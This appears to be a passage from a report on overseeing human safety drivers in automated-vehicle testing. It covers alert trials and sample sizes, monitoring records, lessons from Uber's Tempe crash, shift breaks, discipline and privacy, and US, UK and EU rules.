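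Simulators and test tracks distort results in different ways. A simulator can safely simulate a child in front of the car or a junction full of traffic, but drivers may be careless because nobody can get hurt. They may also be unusually watchful because they expect something to happen during the session. AVSC warns that simulators can't fully reproduce the feel of driving, which makes them particularly weak for testing brake pulses and belt tugs.

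A track provides real motion and brakes, but it usually has little traffic. Drivers may also assume, as some participants in the Volvo experiments did, that the researchers wouldn't let them have a dangerous crash. It makes sense to use a simulator to reject poor designs cheaply, then test the remaining one or two on a track.

### Telling understanding from reflex

A driver who brakes hard at every tone would do very well in the trial described above. To check whether drivers understand the situation, the company can give a separate group the same alert on an empty road. If this group brakes as hard as the drivers who faced an obstacle, they are probably reacting to the sound and not to what they see.

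The obstacle can also require drivers to choose which way to steer around it, with the free lane on the left for half of them and on the right for the others. Drivers who steer without taking in the scene will choose wrongly about half the time, however fast they react.

Interviews add some detail, since the researcher can ask the driver what the hazard was, where it was and whether the car was already slowing. But people tend to fill gaps in their memory after a fright, so the camera footage and the steering record are better evidence than the driver's account.

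### How many drivers are enough

Suppose that 60 safety drivers take part with the alert on and all of them avoid the obstacle. The alert may still fail fairly often. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the result can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

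The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, unless that number is very small.

| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to several groups in Brown's brake pulse experiment whose eight drivers all stopped. One failure in 60 trials would raise the limit from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

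These figures apply only if the trials are independent, and ten trials with each of six drivers are not. If one safety driver in ten ignores the alert completely, a sample of six drivers has a 53% chance of including none of these drivers, however many times each driver repeats the test. With 60 drivers, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

If a fleet's 100 drivers each supervised for four hours a day and met a hazard that needs a response once every 500 hours, the fleet would meet about four such hazards every five days. At a 5% failure rate, drivers would fail to respond properly to one about every 25 days. Not every failure would end in a crash, but few companies would find that rate acceptable.

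Comparing two groups takes even more people. In the Volvo experiments, 28% of the drivers who had to act for themselves hit the obstacle. If an alert cut that rate to 5%, a trial would need about 40 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the alert only halved the rate, to 14%, the trial would need about 132 in each group, or 264 in total, which is more than the 254 drivers Uber employed in Tempe.

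Most test companies will therefore never prove from a trial that an alert is safe. A trial of 40 or 60 people can still expose a bad design. Measuring response times helps because they can show a delay even when the driver avoids the obstacle. Companies could learn more by running the same trial and pooling their results.

### What to record in service

Once the alert is in use on the road, the company can collect far more data, but without a comparison group or a known hazard. Most warning signs also have harmless explanations.

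| Record | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per hour of automated driving | Drivers are losing attention, or the alert has become too sensitive | The route has changed |
| Repeat alerts for one driver | Fatigue or a bad habit | The camera reads that driver's face poorly |
| Long or frequent looks away | A phone or another distraction | Mirror checks at a difficult junction |
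| Very short looks at the road after a reminder | The driver has learned how to clear the reminder | The driver was already aware of the traffic |
| Muted or ignored alerts | The driver no longer trusts the alert | The speaker has failed |
| Takeovers just after an alert | False alarms are startling the driver | The hazard was real |

TRL found continuing concern about high rates of false alerts from driver monitors, so someone should watch the video before confronting a driver about an alert. The company should also compare the monitor's output with a sample of video that a person has checked, because a monitor that misses distraction can make drivers seem more attentive than they are.

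Chance alone will make some drivers look worse than others. Suppose a fleet averages one unanswered reminder every 5 hours, so that a driver who supervises for 20 hours a week averages four. If these came at random, about 21% of ordinary drivers would have six or more in a given week. In a workforce the size of Uber's in Tempe, a supervisor who set the limit at six would call in about 55 drivers a week because of chance alone. A limit of ten would reduce that to about two.

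Real lapses come in clusters, for example on a dull stretch of road or near the end of a shift, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Comparisons are fairer between drivers on the same route at the same time of day.

### What Uber's video reviews missed

Uber told the NTSB that before the Tempe crash its managers had made random spot-checks of the cabin video, but it could not document how many. It kept records only when a check found an infraction, and most checks followed a report that something was wrong.

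The 18 phone violations that Uber had found by February 2018 therefore don't give a rate, because they could have come from 20 checks or 2,000. They do show that Uber knew about the problem at least a month before the crash, and that rare checks were enough to find it repeatedly.

The system relied heavily on drivers to report themselves and each other. No colleague reported the driver in the Tempe crash, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her video. She had a clean disciplinary record and received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, which was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, not on whether she watched the road.

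Even a light random check could have revealed how often the driver looked down. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Ten still images taken at random while the car was moving would have had a 98% chance of showing at least one such look, and would have shown three or four on average. A supervisor who sees a driver looking down in three of the ten images should watch the video, though a single look proves little.

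Such checks need not take long. Uber had 16 supervisors in Tempe, or about one for every 16 drivers. At five seconds an image, a supervisor could check ten images from each driver in about 13 minutes per shift. The method is much less likely to catch occasional phone use. If a driver looked at a phone for 10 minutes of a four-hour shift, the ten images would include a moment of phone use only about a third of the time.

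The camera system that triggered Uber's later chime also sent a report to the driver's supervisor, who watched the video and decided whether to act. An outside review that Uber commissioned recommended periodic, unannounced checks on drivers.

The NTSB cautiously concluded that live monitoring and a second operator begin to address the failures of oversight. Random checks remain necessary alongside automatic reports, because a supervisor who watches only what the camera flags will never see what it misses.

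### Breaks and time at the wheel

Before the crash, Uber recommended a 20-minute break every 2.5 hours but did not require one that early. When testing resumed, it cut the driving limit from 10 hours per shift to four and required a break after two. A two-person crew could cover an eight-hour shift by swapping seats, although the passenger's job of watching the road and tagging events is also tiring.

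The new limits are sensible, but they would not have prevented the Tempe crash. The driver had been at the wheel for about 45 minutes that evening, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. Automation complacency can appear within half an hour, so a company can't rely on breaks to control it.

AVSC acknowledges that research on shift lengths for safety drivers is not definitive and points instead to other kinds of transport. US rules, for instance, allow truck drivers up to 11 hours of driving with cargo, but that seems a poor guide to how long someone can watch a machine drive. AVSC's own baseline of a 15-minute break every two hours is a better starting point, and it advises companies to adjust breaks to the difficulty of the route and the maturity of the ADS.

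A company can use its own records to improve on that baseline. If drivers' glances away from the road become noticeably longer after 90 minutes, the break should come before then. Drivers also need to be able to stop early without losing pay or favour. A month before the crash, Uber reminded supervisors in a memo that tired drivers could go home without being disciplined, but that memo was its only communication with drivers about fatigue.

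### Coaching, discipline and hidden errors

Drivers who know how the company judges them may learn to satisfy the monitoring system instead of watching the road. They can answer reminders with a quick glance, hold a phone where the camera records looking at it as looking through the windscreen, or leave their late reactions out of the briefing after the trip. Their measured performance then improves without any gain in safety.

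Bonuses for a low alert count would encourage all of this. The company should instead check whether different records agree. If a driver's reminders fall sharply but hard braking and late takeovers do not, someone should look at the video. A fall to zero may mean the camera has stopped working.

Uber's disciplinary policy shows how hard it is to get honest reports. The company encouraged drivers to report their own violations, but it classed phone use as a critical infraction, which was supposed to lead to dismissal. Few people would report a violation that could get them fired. In practice, Uber dismissed only half of the drivers it caught, so the penalty was also unpredictable.

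Uber told the NTSB that it used its new monitoring system as a coaching tool. Coaching suits unintentional lapses, because drivers can learn from the video when and where their attention fades. AVSC recommends remedial training when a driver's skills decline or a performance review finds a problem. But coaching alone is too weak a response to someone who watches television at the wheel, and a colleague who sees that person return the next day may conclude that the rule doesn't matter.

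It seems best to treat deliberate violations differently from unintended lapses. A driver who uses a phone, covers the camera or disables an alert should stop driving at once, and the company should investigate before deciding whether they can return. A driver who drifts off and reports it should get a break and some help, with no mark against them. Repeated drifting may still mean the person is unsuited to the job, but moving them to other work need not be a punishment.

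Drivers should also be able to complain about the alerts. A driver who mutes a chime may be careless, or may be the only person who has noticed a fault, such as the chime sounding every time the car passes a certain bus stop. After the crash, Uber introduced a scheme that let any employee report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop.

Constant filming reduces the privacy of the people in the car, and drivers who feel spied on are less likely to be open about mistakes. SAE International leaves data collection and retention out of its road-testing guidance, but reminds companies to follow privacy law, keep auditable procedures and preserve reliable recordings for crash investigations. These aims partly conflict, because deleting video early protects privacy but an investigator may need it months later.

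A reasonable compromise is to delete routine video after a few weeks and keep footage of crashes, alerts under review and disputed events longer. The camera should be off during breaks. Drivers should know who can watch the video and why, and should be able to see any clip the company uses against them.

### What the rules require

The most detailed guidance on overseeing safety drivers is voluntary. AVSC asks companies to record and monitor the driver's state, with live warnings where the system allows. If there are no live warnings, it asks that someone review the trip data periodically to assess the driver's attention. AVSC also asks for a written policy on working hours and breaks, random drug tests and regular re-evaluation of driving skills. SAE International's 2020 guidance recommends pairing new test drivers with experienced ones.

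*Trucking Fleet Concept of Operations for Automated Driving System-equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2024) collects practices for bringing automated trucks into existing fleets. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) prepared the research report, and the US truck safety agency published it. Companies are not required to follow it.

In the United States, the states regulate how vehicles operate on public roads. When the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash in 2019, Arizona had no safety requirements specific to automated vehicles with a person inside. Uber's cars were also too light to count as commercial vehicles under federal rules.

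California adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the country. The full text, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires a safety driver to:

- know the limits of the ADS and be able to take over immediately;
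- have held a valid licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that caused injury or death;
- have no conviction for driving under the influence in the past 10 years;
- complete a training programme that includes recovering from hazardous situations.

The company must immediately remove a driver who no longer meets the eligibility requirements. Safety drivers of vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more must also follow the hours-of-service rules for commercial drivers and take part in drug and alcohol testing.

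The sections on safety drivers do not require a camera facing the driver, a review of video or, for lighter vehicles, any breaks. A company that wants to use remote drivers must explain how it will prevent fatigue, but those sections do not require this for the person in the driver's seat. Applicants for a testing permit must submit a safety case, a structured argument that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case must also cover how people interact with the system, and a company could include the results of its alert trial there.

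A company must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before applying to test most light vehicles without anyone at the wheel. At 25 mph, that takes about 2,000 hours. If a hazard that needs the driver's response occurs every 500 hours, a driver would have to respond only about four times in those miles. Meeting the requirement may provide some information about the ADS, but it can't replace testing the driver's alerts.

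Police can now provide an outside check. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), since 1 July 2026 officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance for an alleged traffic violation, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. When a safety driver is in the car, the company should ask both why the ADS committed the violation and why the driver didn't prevent it.

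The UK has relied on a code of practice for trials. The *NTC submission* from Optalert, which sells drowsiness monitors, quotes the 2015 version, which asked organisations to develop "robust procedures" to keep test drivers alert and free of fatigue. The government issued a newer code in 2019. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a system for authorising self-driving vehicles but does not itself set shift lengths for safety drivers.

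In the EU, member states authorise road trials, so the conditions for safety drivers vary by country. EU law requires distraction warnings in new cars, but that requirement doesn't cover how an employer supervises its staff. Data protection law in the UK and the EU applies to video of identifiable drivers, so a company testing there needs to justify what it records and how long it keeps the footage.
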